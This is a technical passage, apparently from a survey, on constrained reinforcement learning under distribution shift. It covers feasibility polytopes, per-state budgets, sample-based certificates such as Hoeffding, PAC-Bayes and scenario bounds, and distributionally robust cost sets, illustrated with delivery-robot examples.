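The left side is linear in ρ, so the starting distributions that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary. With several budgets, the distributions that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a region with flat sides. For the policy that goes fast from B half the time, this region contains every mix with at most 20% B. Calculating the region requires one expected cost for each start and no further training. The result is exact if those costs are exact, but for a robot with a continuous state space they are usually estimated by a neural network or from sampled episodes.

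A policy can also be feasible but needlessly cautious. Tercan and Ozay measure both failures with (δ, ε)-regret. In terms of costs, δ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget, and ε is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that may exceed the budget by the same δ. When half the episodes start at B, the policy that goes fast from B half the time has δ = 0.3 and ε = 0, because its expected cost of 1.5 is 0.3 over budget and no policy with that expected cost could earn more.

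Finding the distributions for which a policy is feasible and loses at most ε relative to the optimal reward requires knowing that optimal reward for each distribution. Tercan and Ozay replace it with the dual bound, which adds a linear constraint to the polytope. Every distribution in the resulting polytope meets both conditions, though the polytope may exclude others that also do. For the same policy and ε = 0.01, it contains the mixes with 16% to 20% B. The policy also loses at most 0.01 when B's share is 2% or less, but the polytope excludes those mixes because the bound is too loose there.

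They compared the dual bound with two alternatives on 100 randomly generated CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They solved each CMDP for a uniform starting distribution and then bounded the optimal reward for other distributions, grouped by total variation distance. The perturbation bound uses how sensitive the linear program's solution is to a change in ρ. The concavity bound combines the optimal rewards from every individual start, so it requires solving the problem once per state and once more for the uniform distribution. The table gives the median gap between each bound and the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum, and includes their second test problem, a pendulum over water.

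| Problem | Bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random CMDPs | Dual | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random CMDPs | Perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random CMDPs | Concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Water pendulum | Dual | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Water pendulum | Perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

The dual bound is very tight even for distant distributions, but it gives only an upper limit on the optimal reward, while the other two bounds also give lower limits. The random problems are probably an easy test, because they have so many transitions between states that the starting state soon has little effect on an episode. The pendulum has more realistic structure, and the bound is even tighter there. However, a tight bound on the reward an optimal policy could earn is not evidence that the existing policy is within budget.

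The task is to balance the pendulum upright. Its pivot is at the water's surface, so the lower half of its swing is under water. One constraint limits the time under water, and the other limits the energy used for torque. Tercan and Ozay divided the angles and speeds into 2,500 states and computed optimal policies for three starting distributions: mostly near the top, mostly near the bottom, and uniform. They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each policy was feasible and within 0.01 of the optimal reward.

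| Starts used to compute the policy | Share inside the polytope | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Near the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The policy computed for starts near the top exceeded its torque budget under most other starting distributions. A pendulum that starts almost upright needs little torque to stay there, and it rarely visits other positions. Large torques in those positions therefore add almost nothing to the expected cost, and the optimal policy uses them freely. When episodes begin in those positions, the large torques raise the expected cost substantially.

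The policy computed for starts near the bottom has the worst score, but for a different reason. Tercan and Ozay found that this policy and the uniform policy were feasible for a wider range of starting distributions but tended to lose some reward by using torque cautiously. An engineer mainly concerned with the budget might well prefer the policy that scores 0.01 to the one that scores 0.26, so it helps to record feasibility and lost reward separately.

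Even the uniform policy stayed within budget only about half the time. This is roughly what we would expect if it used its whole budget under the uniform distribution, because random distributions scatter around the uniform one and about half of them lead to a higher expected cost.

Computing the shares from the polytopes took 0.03 seconds, while solving the CMDP again for every distribution took about 16 minutes. Tercan and Ozay also took three distributions on which the top-start policy had failed and bounded its lost reward over all mixtures of them. The bound was 0.29, and they found a loss of 0.24 by sampling mixtures, so the true maximum is between 0.24 and 0.29. Because the bound is linear, they only had to check it at the three original distributions. The same approach works for other sets with flat sides, including some of the ambiguity sets used in robust training.

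### Making a policy feasible from more starts

A policy that can observe and remember its starting state can follow a separate plan for each start. Tercan and Ozay note that when only the starting distribution is uncertain, this is enough to find the best policy that is feasible for every distribution. In Haviv's example, the policy would choose a at the junction if it came from the original start, and b if it began at the junction. However, each start becomes a separate optimization problem, which makes 2,500 problems for the pendulum. Memory also doesn't help with features of the start that the sensors cannot detect.

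Another approach trains one policy but imposes a budget on each start:

g(s) ≤ d for every starting state s.

If a policy's expected cost is within budget from every starting state in a set, its average cost is within budget for any distribution over those states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) implements this per-state constraint by replacing the single Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each starting state. A low expected cost from one state can then no longer compensate for a high expected cost from another.

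Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher average rewards than earlier methods. The higher rewards must come from more effective training or from starts that the method exempts. The constraint itself cannot produce them if every start can meet its budget, because any policy that meets all the separate budgets also meets the average one.

Separate budgets can also leave some starts uncovered. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers only the starts that have positive probability under the initial-state distribution, so a loading bay missing from the simulator's resets gets no budget of its own. Extending the requirement to all states makes training harder. In *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) limit the probability of reaching forbidden states from every state, and show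 how learning can then become unstable. An action may be safe if the policy acts carefully afterwards but unsafe if the policy keeps repeating it. A naive algorithm classifies the action as safe and adopts it, which makes it unsafe, then drops it, which makes it appear safe again. Their first remedy is stable but produces conservative policies, and a second, heuristic version is less conservative.

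Broadening the starting distribution is simpler because it only requires changing the simulator's reset routine, but it moves the boundary of the feasible set without removing it. In the problem with starts A and B, training with 50% B produces a policy that stays within budget only up to 50% B, and its reward at 20% B falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Giving each start its own budget makes the policy feasible for every mix and lowers that reward by only another 0.01. The extra loss can be much larger in other problems, especially if a policy can barely meet the budget from a common start.

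### Starts from which no policy meets the budget

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. If an episode begins with a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead and no room to swerve, the car will hit it under any policy. Ma and colleagues use emergency braking to illustrate infeasible starts, from which every policy has an expected cost above the budget d.

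When each start has its own budget, the multiplier for an infeasible start keeps rising, so Ma and colleagues use the multipliers to judge which starts are feasible. They take a multiplier of zero to mean that the start is within budget, and a stable positive value to mean that it is exactly at the budget. If the multiplier exceeds a chosen threshold, they treat the start as probably infeasible. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the multiplier might also exceed it for a feasible start from which the policy learns slowly.

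Broad starting distributions make infeasible starts hard to avoid. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a uniform distribution over the states that are not yet unsafe as a common choice, and notes that some of these states will inevitably be infeasible. The method caps the multiplier to keep it from growing without limit. At the cap, the constraint acts as a penalty with a fixed weight. Training still pushes the policy to reduce the cost from an infeasible start, but the method's guarantee no longer covers that start.

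Exempting starts from which no policy can meet the budget can also push the average expected cost over budget. Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 25, and its lowest achievable expected cost is 5 from a clear aisle and 45 from a blocked one. If 10% of episodes begin in blocked aisles, a policy with an expected cost of 25 from clear aisles and 45 from blocked ones meets the separate budget for every start that isn't exempt, but its average expected cost is 27.

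Budgets that differ between starts avoid this. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) takes its limits from a given threshold policy instead of a single number. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, first estimate the lowest achievable expected cost m(s) from each state, and then give each start the budget

m(s) + d − E_ρ[m].

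Each start's budget is its minimum plus an equal share of what remains. For the warehouse robot, the average minimum is 9, which leaves 16 to add to each start's minimum. The budgets are therefore 21 from clear aisles and 61 from blocked ones, which average to the required 25. On three groups of standard tasks, the method's average costs were between 57% and 81% of the budget.

However, the formula uses the training distribution, so it does not protect against a shift. If blocked aisles rise to 30% of starts, budgets of 21 and 61 allow an average cost of 33. The engineer has to lower them to 13 and 53, and the robot then has to act more cautiously even in clear aisles, which have not changed.

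Such a correction is possible only while the average minimum cost is within the budget:

Σ ρ(s) m(s) ≤ d.

For the robot, that means at most 50% blocked aisles. Minimizing cost alone is an ordinary Markov decision process, so one policy achieves the minimum from every start, and a single calculation gives every starting distribution for which some policy is feasible. With several budgets, the policy that minimizes one cost may raise another, so the engineer needs the full linear program. If the policy must also be deterministic, perhaps because a car's random choices would be hard to explain, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that checking feasibility is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

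If more than half the robot's starts are blocked, retraining cannot bring it within budget. The company has to clear some aisles before restarting it, change the robot, or accept a higher cost.

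## Certifying the budget from a finite sample of training scenarios

The calculations so far assumed that the expected cost of each scenario is known. In practice, an engineer has to estimate it from a limited number of episodes. Even if deployment draws its scenarios from the training distribution P, a policy that looks feasible can be over budget, because the N training scenarios may by chance have included too few high-cost ones.

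### Testing a finished policy on fresh scenarios

The simplest certificate requires a finished policy and scenarios not used in its training. The engineer draws N scenarios independently from P and runs one episode in each. Each episode's cost C then has expectation m = E_P[g]. If costs always lie between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured average C̄ is likely to fall below m.

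For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and the independence of the episodes give

Pr(m − C̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−sNt) × (E[e^(s(m − C))])^N.

A standard lemma says that the expectation on the right is at most e^(s²B²/8). The total exponent is then at most −sNt + Ns²B²/8, which is lowest at s = 4t/B², so

Pr(m − C̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²/B²).

Setting the right side equal to δ, the accepted risk of a wrong certificate, and solving for t gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

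E_P[g] ≤ C̄ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

Suppose the delivery robot with a budget of one near-collision per trip never has more than 10 on any trip. With 1,000 trips and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.39. A measured mean of 0.925 therefore shows only that the expected cost is below about 1.31, which does not certify the budget. The measured mean would have to be about 0.61 or lower. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips, reducing it to 0.075 takes about 26,600 trips. In the locomotion tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, where an episode's cost can reach 1,000, certifying a budget of 25 from a measured mean of 20 would take about 60,000 episodes.

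Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable costs possible, with half the episodes costing nothing and half costing B. A policy with a low average cannot vary that much, and a tighter bound takes advantage of this. For two numbers between 0 and 1, let

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, m is at most the largest value satisfying kl(C̄/B ‖ m/B) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N. For the robot, this lowers the certified cost after 1,000 trips from 1.31 to 1.17, and about 9,400 trips with a mean cost of 0.925 are enough to certify the budget.

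At 95% confidence, a policy that is over budget has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This holds only if the engineer fixes the number of episodes, N, in advance. Adding episodes until the policy passes requires a sequential test, which has wider margins.

### Many episodes in few scenarios

Suppose the engineer has only 20 warehouse layouts and runs 50 episodes in each. That also makes 1,000 episodes, but they are not independent draws from P. If 5% of layouts are crowded, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is crowded. In that case, the measured mean would be about 0.5, however many episodes the engineer ran.

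With M scenarios and K episodes in each, the variance of the measured average is

(variance of g between scenarios)/M + (average variance within a scenario)/(MK).

More episodes per scenario reduce only the second term. The engineer can get a valid certificate by treating the average cost in each layout as a single observation. With 20 observations, Hoeffding's margin is 2.7, nearly three times the budget. If new scenarios are easy to obtain, as in a simulator that generates them, running one episode in each is the best use of a fixed number of episodes. Repeating episodes in a scenario makes sense when new scenarios are hard to obtain, as with physical test courses or patients.

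### Scenarios that shaped the policy

The bounds above do not hold for the scenarios used in training, because training favors policies that happened to do well in them. Suppose an engineer tries 50 policies on the same 1,000 trips, and each policy's cost per trip has a true mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.85. If the errors in their averages were independent, the lowest of the 50 averages would typically be about 0.97. The engineer would pick the policy with that average and believe it was within budget, although all 50 policies exceed the budget.

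For a fixed list of candidates, a union bound corrects this. The chance that any of 50 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so limiting each to δ/50 keeps the total at or below δ. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(50/δ) widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.39 to 0.59, and the certificate holds for whichever policy the engineer picks.

A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so the policies it can represent cannot be counted. The network may also be flexible enough to memorize its training scenarios. A policy that recognized each of its 1,000 training layouts and followed a memorized route could incur no cost in any of them but a high cost in every other layout. A bound based on training scenarios therefore has to account for how closely training could have fitted the policy to those scenarios.

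### PAC-Bayes control

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) obtains such a bound by reducing policy learning to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to assign labels to inputs, and a loss measures its errors. Each training environment is an input, the trajectory that the policy produces there through the robot's physics is the assigned label, and the trajectory's cost is the loss. The paper's "environment" covers everything external to the robot, so it corresponds to a scenario. The supervised learning theorems it uses require only independent inputs and a loss between 0 and 1, so the dynamics and sensors can be as complicated as a simulator can handle.

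PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the error is small. The method works with probability distributions over policies:

1. Before looking at the training environments, choose a prior μ₀ over policies. The guarantee holds for any prior, but a poor one makes the bound loose.
2. Draw N environments from P and simulate policies in them.
3. Choose a posterior μ, a new distribution over policies, that minimizes the bound below.
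4. Deploy a policy drawn at random from μ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of environments,

expected cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL(μ‖μ₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(μ‖μ₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(μ/μ₀) under μ. It is zero if μ equals μ₀ after training and grows as μ concentrates on policies with low prior probability. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, it is at most ln 50, or about 3.9, which it reaches when μ puts all its probability on one policy. To compute the final bound, Majumdar and colleagues use the tighter form, in which kl(training cost ‖ expected cost) is at most (KL(μ‖μ₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N.

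Their first test is a simulated ground robot that drives at a constant speed among 20 to 40 cylinders, using a depth sensor with 20 rays. The 50 policies differ in how strongly they steer away from nearby obstacles. The cost is 1 for a collision within 100 time steps and 0 otherwise, so expected cost is the collision probability. With 100 training environments and 99% confidence, they certified a collision rate of at most 17.8%. The true rate, estimated from 100,000 new environments, was 8.7%. With 1,000 training environments, the certified bound was 12.1% and the true rate was 8.8%. With 10,000, the bound was 9.6% and the true rate was 8.3%.

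The method also works for neural networks. A robot arm trained on 2,000 objects had a guaranteed grasping success rate of 70.6% on new objects and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 test objects. A network trained without the divergence penalty succeeded on 78.0%, so in this case the penalty both provided a guarantee and improved performance.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a small drone's controller in 1,000 simulated environments and certified a success rate of 88.6% in new environments from the same simulator. The real drone then avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 flights in a netted area. The certificate applies to those flights only if the simulator matches the real aircraft and the netted area. Twenty flights are weak evidence that it does, since a drone with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in at least 18 of them about 9% of the time.

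### Using the bound for a budget

PAC-Bayes control minimizes a cost and has no separate reward, but the bound holds for every posterior at once, whatever the reason for choosing it. An engineer can therefore divide costs by their maximum B, compute the bound, and maximize reward over all posteriors for which

B × (bound on the scaled cost) ≤ d.

Suppose the delivery company uses 1,000 training trips to choose one of 50 policies, with a uniform prior and 95% confidence. The tighter form certifies the budget of 1 if the chosen policy's mean cost on the training trips is at most about 0.58. A union bound does better here, with a threshold of 0.66, and a test on 1,000 fresh trips raises the threshold to 0.77. PAC-Bayes is most useful when a union bound is impossible, as with neural networks, or when many policies do well and the posterior can spread over them, which keeps the divergence small.

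The certificate also averages over the random choice of policy. If the company draws a new policy from μ before each trip, the average applies to every robot. If it draws one policy and installs it on every robot, that policy may exceed the budget even if the average over μ does not. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may need deterministic policies, which they leave to future work. For now, the engineer can draw one policy and test it on fresh scenarios.

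### Allowing for a stated shift

Majumdar and colleagues extend the guarantee to any deployment distribution Q whose divergence KL(Q‖P) is at most a stated limit r, which also defines one of the ambiguity sets used in robust training. They first find the highest expected cost c under P consistent with the training data, and then the highest c′ for which kl(c′‖c) ≤ r.

The experiment testing the extension changed the distribution of obstacle sizes between training and testing. Thin cylinders were more likely in training, while test radii were uniform between 0.1 and 1.1 metres, so the average radius was 0.11 metres larger than in training. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.0819. In the table of collision rates, the first pair of columns is for a policy trained and tested without a shift, and the second pair is for a policy trained to minimize the robust bound and tested on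 the larger obstacles.

| Training environments | Certified, no shift | True, no shift | Certified for any shift up to 0.0819 | True, larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.185 | 0.080 |

Sampling more training environments cannot close the gap between the last two columns. Even if the engineer knew that the collision rate in training was exactly 0.054, a divergence of 0.0819 would still allow a rate of up to about 0.167. The bound has to cover the worst Q within the divergence limit, which shifts probability to the environments where the robot crashes. A general increase in obstacle size is a much milder shift.

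For the delivery robot, raising the share of crowded trips from 5% to 15% produces a divergence of about 0.070, so a limit of 0.0819 would cover it. The guarantee would then allow an expected cost of up to 2.29, compared with the true expected cost of 1.775. No finite limit covers a loading bay that never appears in training, because KL(Q‖P) is infinite when Q gives positive probability to scenarios that have zero probability under P.

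### Learning under a constraint

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask when a learner can satisfy a constraint on new data after enforcing it on a sample. They call a class of models PACC learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough samples produce a model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the best feasible objective and exceeds each limit on expected loss by at most ε. They prove that every class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. Minimizing the average loss subject to the constraints on the sample is enough, given a number of samples proportional to

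(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Constraints therefore do not change how the required number of samples grows.

If each scenario is a data point and each episode's cost is a loss, the theorem gives the guarantee that a designer of constrained policies wants. The guarantee allows expected cost to exceed the budget by up to ε, so the designer has to train with a budget of d − ε to be feasible for d. But the theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, and the VC dimension of a policy network acting through a simulator is very hard to calculate. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which more scenarios improve the guarantee, but not a numerical bound that could certify the budget.

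Finding the best neural network that satisfies the sample constraints is also difficult, so Chamon and Ribeiro analyze a Lagrangian algorithm similar to those used in constrained reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes that the losses are convex functions of the model's output, which suits their experiments on fair and robust classification but not episodes in which each action changes later states. They suggest that similar arguments could support a theory for reinforcement learning. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) continues this line of work for constraints that must hold at individual data points.

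In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) bound a policy's expected cost in a new CMDP. The CMDPs, or tasks, may differ in rewards, costs, starting distributions and transition probabilities, but training and deployment draw them from the same distribution. The algorithm samples many tasks in simulation and keeps a subset in which every pair differs by more than ε in at least one of these components. It then finds a single policy whose expected cost is at least ξ below the budget d in every kept task. A new task is very likely to lie within ε of a kept task, in which case the policy's expected cost there is at most d − ξ + εL, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)² and γ is the discount factor.

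This is stronger than a budget on the average because it holds for every mix of the covered tasks. But it requires a huge number of samples and a policy that can meet the budget by a margin ξ in every task. The proof requires (8L + 18)ε ≤ ξ, so with γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, ε can be at most about 0.00065. If tasks vary uniformly in one parameter, the number of neighborhoods needed to cover them grows like 1/ε, or about 1,500. With two parameters, it grows like 1/ε², or about 2.4 million. The algorithm also begins by sampling (ln δ)²/δ² tasks, which is 48 million for δ = 0.001, and the proof still allows a failure probability of at least 2.5%. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a 7 × 7 grid world. Their theorem shows that one policy can be feasible on unseen tasks, but testing a policy on fresh scenarios can certify it with far fewer samples.

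### The scenario approach

Control engineers often use the scenario approach, whose theory owes much to Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. It limits the probability that a new scenario violates a constraint. As *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes it, the designer replaces a probabilistic constraint with N independently sampled copies and requires the solution to satisfy all of them. For a convex problem with n decision variables, the probability that the solution's violation probability exceeds ε is at most

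Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

Only a few scenarios determine the solution. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines a support constraint as a scenario whose removal would improve the optimum. A convex problem with n variables has at most n of them. The solution can violate a new scenario's constraint only if that scenario would become a support constraint when added to the sample. If the sample has N scenarios, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a violation is on average at most n/(N + 1). With ten variables, 311 scenarios are enough for 95% confidence that the solution violates the constraint in at most 5% of new scenarios.

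Training a neural-network policy is a non-convex problem with many variables. In *Non-convex scenario optimization*, Garatti and Campi (2024) extend to non-convex problems earlier results that assess a solution after it has been computed. These results use the solution's complexity, which is the number of scenarios in the smallest subset that would have produced the same solution. In *The scenario approach as a general tool for risk control*, Garatti and Campi show that the complexity gives an accurate estimate of the violation probability, whatever distribution the scenarios come from. They argue that setting data aside for validation is therefore wasteful.

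That argument is strong when data are scarce and the solution depends on a few scenarios, but it is weaker for a policy trained by gradient descent. The theory assumes that adding a scenario the solution already satisfies leaves the solution unchanged, whereas each extra scenario usually shifts a neural network's parameters slightly. The complexity may then be close to N, which makes the bound almost uninformative. Gallo, Falsone and colleagues (2026) obtain certificates for another class of non-convex problems, in which the uncertainty enters the constraint as an added term that is independent of the decision. Episode costs rarely have that form, because the cost of an episode in a crowded corridor, for example, depends on how the robot drives.

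The approach is easy to apply to a policy that is already fixed. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) runs the policy for N episodes and counts those that violate a safety property. If none do, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. At 95% confidence, the bound is 5% after 59 episodes without a violation and 0.3% after 1,000. If k episodes violate the property, a binomial sum gives the corresponding bound.

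This can also certify an expected-cost budget. Suppose a more cautious delivery robot has at most 0.9 near-collisions, on a scale that allows fractions, in each of 1,000 test trips. If the engineer chose the 0.9 threshold beforehand, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of trips exceed it. Since no trip costs more than 10, the expected cost is at most 0.9 + 0.003 × 9.1, or about 0.93, which is within the budget of 1. Hoeffding's inequality could not certify the budget from a measured mean of 0.9 over the same 1,000 trips. Bounding the expected cost this way is less useful for a policy with frequent high-cost trips.

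More training after the test invalidates the certificate, because the new policy produces different trajectories. This affects methods such as *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), which uses sampled scenarios to identify states that may be unsafe and trains the policy further on them. Cloete and colleagues preserve a guarantee by limiting how much the policy changes. If no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, the violation probability grows by a factor of at most α^T over T steps. With 100 steps, α = 1.01 raises a 0.3% limit on that probability to 0.8%, but α = 1.05 raises it to 39%. Their theorem also covers a change in the initial-state distribution. If no starting state becomes more than three times as frequent, and the policy and dynamics stay the same, the violation probability at most triples.

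### Learning one unknown environment

Results on the sample complexity of CMDPs use similar language but usually concern a single environment with unknown transition probabilities. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, consider S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a fixed starting state. Their algorithm tries every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and searches for the best policy under any probabilities close to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds each of k budgets by at most ε, after

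(256/ε²) S²AH³ ln(12(k + 2)SAH/δ)

samples. The number of budgets matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. The constants make the bound very pessimistic. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and one budget, with ε = δ = 0.05, it asks for about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

Meeting the budget exactly takes more data than meeting it approximately. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) meet it exactly by training with a tighter budget. For finite CMDPs, this takes roughly 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples, where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 10, that is 100 times as many.

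PAC-Bayes methods can also address a single environment. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that accounts for the dependence between successive steps of an episode. The bound relies on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution over states barely depends on the starting state. If the state included a warehouse layout that stays fixed throughout an episode, the mixing time would be infinite, because the distribution would always depend on the initial layout.

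A designer can turn a set of scenarios into one large CMDP by including the scenario in the state. The results above then apply only if the designer has sampled every action in every state of every scenario and knows the distribution over scenarios. With a million samples from one warehouse, the designer can estimate its transition probabilities very accurately, but those samples don't show how often the robot will start in a different warehouse.

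## Choosing a set of deployment distributions and computing the worst case

A certificate for the training distribution does not cover a December in which twice as many of the delivery robot's trips are crowded. If the engineer knew the December mix, they could reweight the training log. Usually they know only roughly how far the mix might move, so they choose an ambiguity set U of possible deployment distributions and require

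max E_Q[g] ≤ d, where the maximum is over every Q in U.

A constraint that must hold under the worst distribution in a chosen set is called distributionally robust. Operations researchers have studied such worst cases since 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). A larger set covers more shifts but may force the policy to give up more reward. With several budgets, the engineer calculates a separate worst case for each cost, since crowds may cause the most near-collisions and long routes the most battery wear.

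### Lists of mixes

The simplest ambiguity set is a list of distributions. Suppose the delivery company expects 5% crowded trips in an ordinary week, 10% in December and 15% during a street festival. The robot's expected costs are then 0.925, 1.35 and 1.775, so the worst case is 1.775, which exceeds the budget of 1.

Expected cost is linear in the scenario frequencies, so the worst case over the listed mixes is also the worst case over every blend of them (their convex hull). The average cost per trip is therefore at most 1.775, however many festival weeks a year contains.

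Meeting the constraint for every mix on the list doesn't guarantee that it holds outside their hull, for example in a week with 20% crowded trips. To cover every possible distribution, the engineer could list a mix for each scenario that contains only that scenario. The hull then includes all distributions over the scenarios, and the constraint becomes g(ξ) ≤ d for every scenario, like the separate budgets for each starting state.

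### Bounded density ratios and conditional value at risk

An engineer who cannot list the possible mixes may still be able to limit how much more frequent any scenario becomes. For some α between 0 and 1, let U contain every Q with

Q(ξ) ≤ P(ξ)/α for every scenario ξ.

With α = 1/2, no scenario can become more than twice as frequent as in training. The worst-case distribution gives the highest-cost scenario its maximum frequency, then the next highest, until the frequencies add up to 1. These scenarios made up a share α of training, so the worst-case cost is the mean of g over the highest-cost α share of scenarios. This mean is the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

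For the robot, the costliest half of training trips consists of the 5% that are crowded and another 45% that are routine. Their mean cost is (0.05 × 9 + 0.45 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1.35, the same as when 10% of trips are crowded. If the routine cost stays the same, the robot has to cut its crowded-trip cost from 9 to 5.5 to meet the budget of 1 in this worst case, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.

There is also a formula that needs no sorting. Write (x)₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number t and any Q in the set,

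E_Q[g] ≤ t + E_Q[(g − t)₊] ≤ t + (1/α) E_P[(g − t)₊].

The second step uses the limit on Q/P. Minimizing the right side over t gives exactly the CVaR, and the best t is the cost at the edge of the worst α share. For the robot, t = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 × 8.5 = 1.35. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) prove this equivalence in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They index CVaR by the share excluded from the average, so their 90% CVaR is the mean of the worst tenth.

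*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that, with m equally likely scenarios and α = n/m, the worst case is the average cost of the n scenarios with the highest costs. With 20 warehouse layouts and α = 0.1, this average covers only two layouts, so an engineer who wants a small α needs many scenarios.

If scenario frequencies have only an upper limit, the worst case can also exclude low-cost scenarios entirely. For example, suppose routine trips are split evenly between morning trips with a cost of 0.45 and evening trips with a cost of 0.55. The worst case for α = 1/2 then excludes the morning trips, and its expected cost rises to 1.395. Requiring every scenario to keep at least 90% of its training frequency brings that cost back to about 1.35.

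### The CVaR of scenarios and the CVaR of episodes

Research on risk-averse reinforcement learning usually applies CVaR to the total cost C of an episode, which also varies by chance within a scenario. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of its episodes and 100 in the rest. The worst tenth of episodes averages 100, but if every episode takes place in the same scenario, g is 10 and so is the scenario CVaR for every α.

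The CVaR of episode costs is never smaller than the CVaR of g at the same α, because averaging within a scenario never makes costs more extreme. It is therefore a safe but sometimes very loose upper bound on the expected cost under the worst mix. In the tests of Tetteh and Fleming, OQ-SAC averaged a cost of 10.7 in its worst tenth of episodes on Walker2d, against a budget of 25. Taken at face value, that figure means the policies would on average stay within budget even if the costliest starting states became ten times as frequent. A high episode CVaR, such as CPO's on PointGoal1, is harder to interpret because it may be due to chance within layouts.

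### Total variation, KL and chi-square sets

Instead of limiting each scenario separately, an engineer can limit the total distance between Q and P. If TV(P, Q) ≤ r, the worst case takes a share r of probability away from the cheapest scenarios and gives it all to the most expensive one:

r × max g + (1 − r) × (mean of g over the costliest 1 − r share).

If a single lowest-cost scenario has probability at least r, this equals the earlier total variation bound, E_P[g] + r (max g − min g). For the robot with r = 0.05, the bound is 0.925 + 0.05 × 8.5 = 1.35.

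For the set KL(Q‖P) ≤ r, the worst case follows from an inequality that holds for every function f:

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f].

Setting f = g/τ for some τ > 0 and multiplying by τ gives

E_Q[g] ≤ τ r + τ ln E_P[e^(g/τ)],

and the smallest value of the right side over all τ is the worst case. The worst distribution multiplies each scenario's frequency by a factor proportional to e^(g/τ), so it favours costly scenarios without eliminating cheap ones. For the robot, a mix with 10% crowded trips has a divergence of 0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95), or about 0.021. With that radius, the best τ is about 11.4 and the worst case is again 1.35.

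This bound is tighter than the robust PAC-Bayes bound because it uses the cost of each kind of trip, rather than only the average and the maximum. For a divergence of 0.0819, the earlier calculation bounded the expected cost at 2.29. With crowded trips known to cost 9 and routine trips 0.5, the worst case is about 1.85.

The chi-square divergence squares the relative changes in frequency:

χ²(Q, P) = Σ (Q(ξ) − P(ξ))² / P(ξ).

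It equals the variance of the importance weights Q/P, so a radius of r contains exactly the mixes for which the approximate effective sample size of a training log is at least N/(1 + r). To bound the expected cost, write the change as

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = Σ P(ξ) (Q(ξ)/P(ξ) − 1) (g(ξ) − E_P[g]).

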